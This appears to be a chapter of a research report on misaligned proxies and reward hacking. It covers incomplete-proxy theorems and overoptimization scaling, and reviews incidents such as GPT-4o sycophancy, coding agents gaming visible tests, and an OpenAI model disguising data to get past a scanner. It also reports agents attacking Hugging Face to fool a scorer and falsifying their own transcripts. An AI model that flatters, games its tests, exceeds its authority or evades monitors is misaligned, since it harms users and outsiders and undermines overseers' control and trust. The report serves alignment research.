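Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes. A state s lists the level of each attribute, and U(s) is the value the person places on that state. She wants more of every attribute, so U rises whenever any of them rises. Limited resources impose a constraint g(s) ≤ 0, where g also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute i can fall no lower than bᵢ.

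The person can change the world only through a robot. She gives it a proxy that rises with each of J of the L attributes and ignores the rest, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the state gradually, within the constraint, and pushes the proxy toward its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results do not depend on a particular optimization method or on the robot being hostile to the person.

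Their first theorem covers a robot that settles on a final state, z. Every attribute k that the proxy omits ends up at its floor, so zₖ = bₖ. To see why, suppose one of these attributes stayed above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so z could not have been the final state. The omitted attributes fall to their floors even though the proxy gives them zero weight and doesn't penalize them.

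The theorem does not imply that the person ends up worse off. She may care little about the attributes that fall to their minimum values, or she may gain more from the others than she loses.

### A recommendation feed in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and her true value is U = A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so she has the system maximize A + B.

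As an illustration, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The system raises A and B together and takes the resources equally from C and D.

| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True value (U) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

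At first the designer gains. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget of 100, and taking those units from C lowers it only from 7 to about 6.8. The exchange gets steadily worse, and beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), where U is as high as the budget allows, she loses more than she gains with each step. Near the end, the system lowers C from 1 to 0 to raise A from 7 to 7.07.

The proxy, A + B, rises steadily from 2 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have no sign that her true value had peaked and then fallen below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case optimization eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

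This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the same pattern occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

### When the loss has no limit

The feed designer's loss is limited because the system gains nothing by pushing C and D below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep falling. Suppose a feed has just two attributes, engagement (A) and well-being (D), where U = A + D and the constraint is A² + D ≤ 100. It starts with A at 0 and D at 100, and the proxy is A alone. Each additional unit of engagement then lowers well-being by more than the last.

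If well-being has a floor of 0, the system stops at A = 10, where U has fallen from 100 to 10. With a floor of −300, it stops at A = 20, where U is −280. With a floor of −9,900, it stops at A = 100, where U is −9,800. The proxy is the same in all three cases, so the damage depends entirely on how far well-being can fall.

The second theorem's general condition is that, for every u, the states that are possible and worth at least u to the person form a compact set, {s : g(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. Here that means no attribute can increase or decrease forever while the state remains possible and worth at least u. If the condition holds, then for every u, however low, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a level such that if the floor bₖ is below it, the person ends up with u or less.

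The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u to the person. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. If attribute k's floor is low enough, the robot can then lower k a little and raise an attribute the proxy mentions, reaching a higher proxy score than any state worth u or more. A robot that maximizes the proxy score must therefore eventually exceed the starting state's score, and every state that scores higher than the starting state is worth less than u.

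The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can maximize some incomplete proxy along a path where the person's value keeps returning to at least u. For example, suppose the constraint on the two-attribute feed were A + D ≤ 100. Each extra unit of engagement would then reduce well-being by one unit, at every level. The system could raise A and lower D forever while U stayed at 100.

The two feeds differ in whether the exchange gets worse as it proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂g/∂sᵢ), roughly the value the person gains per unit of resources used on it. If every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact, given two further technical conditions. Diminishing returns and rising resource use per unit both make sensitivity fall this way, and both are common, so the condition is easier to meet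 than it looks.

### When an incomplete proxy does no harm

The requirement of a very low floor is harder to meet, because many attributes cannot fall far enough to cause a disaster. An assistant that ignores refundability can at worst lose the traveler the price of a ticket she cannot cancel. The theorem matters more for systems that can affect someone's health, savings or reputation, where omitting a single attribute can do great harm.

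The robot in the model also optimizes completely, whereas real systems often stop well before that. Had the recommendation system stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5), the designer would have gotten the best possible outcome despite the incomplete proxy. But the right stopping point depends on the starting point. If the feed had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), the first step would have done harm. To know when to stop, the designer also needs evidence of her true value from outside the proxy, perhaps from occasional user surveys. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot can help if it leaves unmentioned attributes alone or if the person keeps revising the proxy, though each result needs further assumptions.

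A proxy can also misstate how much each option is worth and still rank the options correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified only when it fails to preserve the order of the person's preferences. A score that doubled the value of every flight would still lead the assistant to book the right one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), however, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe under any amount of optimization only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Few proxies for open-ended tasks will meet that standard, so in practice safety depends on how hard the system optimizes and which options it can reach.

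### Small average errors and large regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices on examples it has not seen. A good result on this test is weaker evidence than it appears that optimizing the model will serve the person well. Suppose the travel assistant can choose among 10,000 flights, and its score matches the traveler's true value on 9,999 of them. The score ignores that the remaining flight requires her to cross a city at night between two airports, so the assistant scores it at −300 when it is worth −1,300 to her. The best flight for her is worth −400, so an assistant that picks the highest score chooses the flight with the night transfer and leaves her 900 worse off than the best flight would have.

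The average error over the flights is only 10 cents. If the traveler picked at random, she would get the bad flight once in 10,000 bookings. The assistant picks it every time because its score of −300 is the highest, and her regret is 900. Choosing the highest score favors options whose scores are too high, so one large error can matter more than thousands of accurate scores. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch.

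*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the same problem as a change in distribution. A reward model learns from one set of responses, and optimization then moves the system toward other responses that score well. Accurate predictions on the original set do not guarantee that the system will behave well after this shift. The reward model needs to be reliable on the responses that optimization will favor, but an ordinary test set contains few of them.

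Reward models do worse on tests that include responses exploiting their common weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one that exploited such a weakness. On average, each model preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. But in a category called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good response only 21.4% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several much smaller ones, so making a reward model larger does not reliably fix its weaknesses.

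Developers can also overestimate how much they will gain from an accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the higher level can raise the true reward much more slowly during training than one at the lower level. The slower model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the system produces at the start, so training changes the system slowly. A developer who chose this model for its accuracy would not harm the person, but would need a lot of training for a small improvement.

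### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers have to measure the true objective repeatedly during optimization to find out where a proxy stops helping, and asking people each time is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the person with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked its responses with the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

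Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization had moved the model. The divergence compares the probabilities that the original and optimized models give to each response. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000.

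With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- For best-of-n sampling, it is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β log d).

The constant α reflects how much the optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly that help wears off. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and the person would have done as well with the original model. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

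Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving the trained model far from the original. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

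They also considered why the gold score falls at all, since an imperfect proxy does not have to cause a decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. If a response scores two points above average on the proxy, its expected true score is one point above average. The true score rises only half as much as the proxy, on average, but optimizing harder still helps.

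Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses that differ from those the proxy learned from. As with persuasion in the tutoring example, a proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long, because longer answers were better in its training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An occasional apology does no harm, but optimizing this score pushes a system to apologize even when nothing went wrong.

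These experiments probably understate the harm to a real person. Gao and colleagues defined the gold model's score as the true objective, so they could not measure any difference between how people label responses and what they want. The person with a table at the fully booked restaurant would have rated her assistant highly, and a proxy that predicted her rating perfectly would still have been wrong about what she wanted.

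### How far feedback can stretch

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the safe amount of optimization grows with the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues looked for one with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score its picks reached at any number of responses.

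The peak grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no errors. A formula using log M without the square root did nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

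Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain from a simplified model in which the true scores of responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the divergence from the original model and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which a share p is relevant. Someone who knew the exact ranking of those relevant responses could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

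The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer could optimize more and still benefit. If log(1 + 2pM) is smaller, further optimization brings no more benefit and risks making things worse. Developers should therefore raise K only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

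This gives developers a way to set a budget before they see any damage, but nobody has tested it fully in practice. Aouad and colleagues selected among responses from an unchanged model instead of training a new one, and they propose testing human preferences and real training next. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, so developers cannot avoid the problem just by dropping the separate reward model.

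*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters as judges of creative writing and trained other models on their verdicts. Larger judges led to better writing, as scored by a separate gold evaluator, even when the judge was larger than the model it was training. But the judges that were best at evaluating a fixed set of texts were not always the best to train on, and some versions saved partway through a judge's own training worked better than the finished judge. A judge's test score therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will provide a good training signal, so a developer has to try it in training.

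### Does a more capable system do more damage?

A more capable system can find higher-scoring options, including ones its designer never thought of. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this makes an incomplete proxy more harmful. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of very different sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true one.

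As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks had a self-driving car merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car were stuck there, and the average commute got longer.

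In the insulin task, the proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the patient wanted the cheapest treatment. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient who put safety first would have been happy with that result.

Checking that the proxy and the person's true reward usually move together may not prevent such losses. The two did move together in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, including some where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower after training than before but generally still high. The ramp example was the exception, with a negative correlation.

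In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the system switched to a different strategy. Someone extrapolating from tests on smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad strategies automatically by comparing each network's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they report did poorly on at least one task.

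Increasing network size did no harm with the other four proxies. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. In another version, the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did, so a proxy can work when one kind of capability increases and still fail when another does.

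Some recent experiments with language models support the worry about capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could score highly by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the proxy instead of doing the task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked at a rate of 0.08, while three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached rates of 0.45 to 0.50. Hacking became common only in models that had learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, which the smallest model had barely done.

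Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size when they compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked after almost the same amount of optimization, and the larger one gained less because it was better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

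Current coding agents show the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues' networks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and tests the agent could run. It then ran hidden tests that required nothing new but used several features together. In a database task, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate how well the user's code works.

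Nearly all the agents passed almost all of the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, but no model closed it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails also has a gap. The smaller gaps of stronger models suggest that lack of skill explains part of the gap. Other cases are almost certainly reward hacking. For example, one agent that was supposed to build a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

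The trends probably differ partly because the systems had different information about their tasks. Pan and colleagues' networks learned about their task only through the flawed reward, so greater capability could only make them better at pursuing that reward. A coding agent also has a specification in plain language, and a stronger model can use it to work out what the user wants beyond passing the tests. If this explanation is right, capability should help less when the instructions are unclear.

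*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and far more of it on problems with ambiguous descriptions. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less on both clear and ambiguous problems. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on the ambiguous ones, so whether greater capability reduces hacking seems to depend partly on how a developer trains its models.

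In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less and benefited more from a reward that took the correct answer into account. The hacking rate was still 11.9% in the best setting, which combined this reward with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Users also tend to give more capable systems harder and longer tasks, which can cancel out the improvement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat. For most models and games, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

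Zhao and colleagues found that length had a similar effect. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000, where an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Length was only a rough guide, because some small tasks required features to interact in difficult ways and some larger ones split easily into separate parts. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the agents kept working.

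## What has the mismatch looked like in deployed systems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that researchers designed to produce a mismatch. Developers and outside investigators have also documented mismatches in systems that people were using or testing for other purposes. These cases are harder to interpret, because several things usually changed at once and outsiders rarely see how a company trained its model. The best-documented cases involve flattery, requirements the user never stated, and actions nobody had authorized.

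### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, and withdrew the update within days. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers meant to please people instead of balanced ones. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

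OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

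Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm in combination. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives the ratings a fifth of the total weight, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises their share to two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then push the model toward flattery, although neither change alone would have reversed the order.

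Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some staff said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

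The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the trial. The travel assistant would likewise have passed any test based on more of its user's choices from the company website.

The update went against OpenAI's own wishes, because its published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. Whether it went against the user's wishes depends on the user and on when someone asks. A person who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan did not get one, but may still have enjoyed the reply and rated it highly. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's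 use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that a single default personality could not capture all their preferences.

The evidence that the update caused the flattery is good, but the evidence about which part of it was responsible is weaker. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part." It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the same model trained with and without the new signal, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

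### Requirements that nobody stated

A system can also disappoint someone who never mentioned what she needed. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the prompts developers write for products built on language models. One of its examples is a travel adviser whose prompt asks for a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. A customer could follow its itinerary and be refused entry at the border.

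The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. At least one of three human annotators had judged each requirement important. They then wrote prompts that stated half of a task's requirements and checked whether the models' answers also met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But on average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

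The models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under particular conditions, such as including a warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that formatting habits are common enough for developers to have trained them into the models. If so, training leads models to provide what most people want most of the time, which serves people in unusual situations poorly.

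When a developer switched to a newer version of the model, accuracy was also nearly twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for such answers might not have known that her product depended on them.

Adding more requirements to a prompt could lower accuracy by 19%, because the models struggled to follow them all and some of them conflicted. Choosing which requirements to state, and how to state them, raised accuracy by an average of 4.8% over the baselines. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

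More recent studies have looked at coding agents, which can inspect a project before they change it. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions between programmers and these agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

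Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice. She never said that each order should be charged once, but she would certainly have agreed if asked.

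To measure how well agents handle such cases, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening request covers at most two, and the agent can discover the rest from the project's files or by running its code. The researchers fixed the requirements before any agent began, so nobody could decide afterwards that a bad result was unintended.

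In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real Upwork freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent has to build new software from an incomplete request. In the standard version, it can question a simulated client only before it starts. The researchers also tested two models with no client contact and with the complete requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the work met every requirement. For TiGanEval, the middle column shows the result after up to four attempts, with a simulated user reporting a problem after each failed one.

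| Benchmark | Model | Incomplete request | After questions or feedback | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| SWE-Clar | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| TiGanEval | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| TiGanEval | GLM-5.3 Flash | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| TiGanEval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| TiGanEval | MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |

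The last column helps separate mismatch from lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the SWE-Clar tasks even with the complete requirements, probably because it lacked the skill. But its success rate was 69 percentage points lower when it had only the client's first request. The eight strongest models on TiGanEval each lost between 53 and 67 points in the same way. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer on SWE-Clar, completed 67% of the tasks after questioning the client.

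Feedback often failed to fix problems. On TiGanEval, the strongest models fixed 45% of reported problems at the next attempt, but 40% remained after two attempts. They usually met the underlying requirements when the full instructions stated them. Liu and colleagues explain that a complaint describes a consequence without giving the rule behind it, as a full specification would. An agent told about one double charge may correct that order without fixing the code that could charge the next customer twice.

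The agents often had the evidence they needed. Liu and colleagues read 100 failed attempts and found that in 72, the main fault was that the agent didn't use or look for evidence about the requirements. In 21, the agent ran a check that revealed the violation but never fixed it. Agents also tend to miss technical details rather than the general aim. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports that three coding agents were most reliable at identifying a task's intent and scope. OpenAI's Codex picked up only 42.0% of the expected information about the code's structure, and Anthropic's Claude Code picked up 54.2%.

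These benchmarks exaggerate how much users lose in ordinary work, because their designers removed requirements on purpose and simulated the users. The 56% figure comes from real use, but from only 100 sessions. Neither benchmark links the failures to a particular training signal. On TiGanEval, telling agents to treat the request as evidence, rather than carry it out literally, raised the share of requirements they met at the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. They still did much worse than the same models given complete requirements.

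### Agents that exceeded their authority

The shop's agent does too little with the owner's request, but other agents have done more than their principals allowed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work by itself for very long periods. Only OpenAI staff could use it, and the company monitored it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

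In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

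This case was partly a failure to convey the goal, like Tim's call to "Jon", because the instructions conflicted. But OpenAI had said where the results should go, and the barrier made OpenAI's wishes even clearer. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

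OpenAI paused access to the model and looked for causes. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Because this training changed the behavior, it is better evidence that forgetting was a cause than an explanation offered afterwards would be. But forgetting accounts for only part of what happened, since the model described its own evasion of a scanner and so had not forgotten the scanner was there. OpenAI also attributes the incidents to persistence, which makes the model useful for hard problems, but doesn't say what in training rewarded the model for persisting past a restriction.

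In a much larger incident that July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills. Each was supposed to work alone on an assigned task, but mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack.

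OpenAI wanted each agent to attempt its own task by the intended route, and an automated scorer decided whether it had passed. METR concluded that agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to fool the scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found how to produce the answers the test required, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to get around.

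Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope," but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Missing information about OpenAI's wishes therefore cannot explain the attack. Under Christiano's definition, the agent's reasoning is clearer evidence of misalignment than Tim's phone call was, because it distinguished what the agent's principal intended from what the agent was about to do.

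Much more is known about what the agents did than about why their training left them disposed to do it. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs. One obvious possible cause is that training rewarded passing scores however the agents obtained them, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test that explanation.

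Both cases arose in internal use or testing and went against the wishes of the developer rather than those of a member of the public, but their effects reached outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, so its complaint also concerns society-AI alignment. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

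### How people find the gap

OpenAI discovered each of its cases in a different way. Tests before release caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra but missed the behavior of the long-running model, which staff discovered by monitoring its use inside the company. The flattery in GPT-4o passed every stage of review, and OpenAI recognized it only after the public had started using the update.

A test before release can prevent harm, but someone first has to think of what to test. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but added tests for it only after the rollback. It also turned the incidents with the long-running model into new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. Testing of this kind improves after each failure, so it does little to protect the first people who encounter a new kind.

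Users can report a problem only if they notice it. A customer will notice a second charge on her card, but someone whose bad plan was warmly praised may give the response a thumbs-up. Flaws are also hard to notice in some of TiGanEval's research tasks. Software that breaks a rule often fails visibly when someone runs it, but a study missing a control still produces results that look normal.

Studies of real conversations can reveal mismatches that users did not report. Liu and colleagues found the omitted requirements by comparing what programmers first asked for with what they turned out to need. This method works only when the need eventually appears in the conversation. If a user accepts flawed work and leaves, the conversation looks like a success.

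OpenAI now uses a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions, because each step may look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since. These results are encouraging, but the company was assessing its own safeguards on failures it already knew about.

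Records of an agent's actions can be unreliable. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, cited by Großmann, models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores could have mistaken this familiarity with tests for safer behavior in use.

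### What finite testing can certify

A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure, which proves that the system can fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe attempts to refute it. On this view, if a system passes 99.9% of cases, the 0.1% it fails matter more, because the claim was that such failures do not happen.

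A system can pass every test and still fail occasionally in use. If it fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had held just one conversation, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would have meant 150,000 failures a week. Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough for a system that people use millions of times, and adds that a single failure can spread if other systems copy it.

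The calculation also holds only if the tests are a random sample of what people will do with the system. They rarely are, and OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. Ten thousand short tasks would have revealed little about an agent that searches for an hour before finding a way past a restriction.

Some researchers have asked whether one could prove that a system is aligned instead of sampling its behavior. Großmann collects results on how hard this is. For ordinary neural networks, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on the hardest cases as the network grows. A 2026 proof shows that deciding whether a network meets a non-trivial alignment requirement on every possible input is at least as hard (NP-hard). For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm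 can answer it correctly in every case. The same work shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

The undecidability result rests on Rice's theorem, a standard computer science result from 1953. It covers any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. A method that could always detect such a property could also be used to predict whether any given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to alignment and argues that no verification method can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use.

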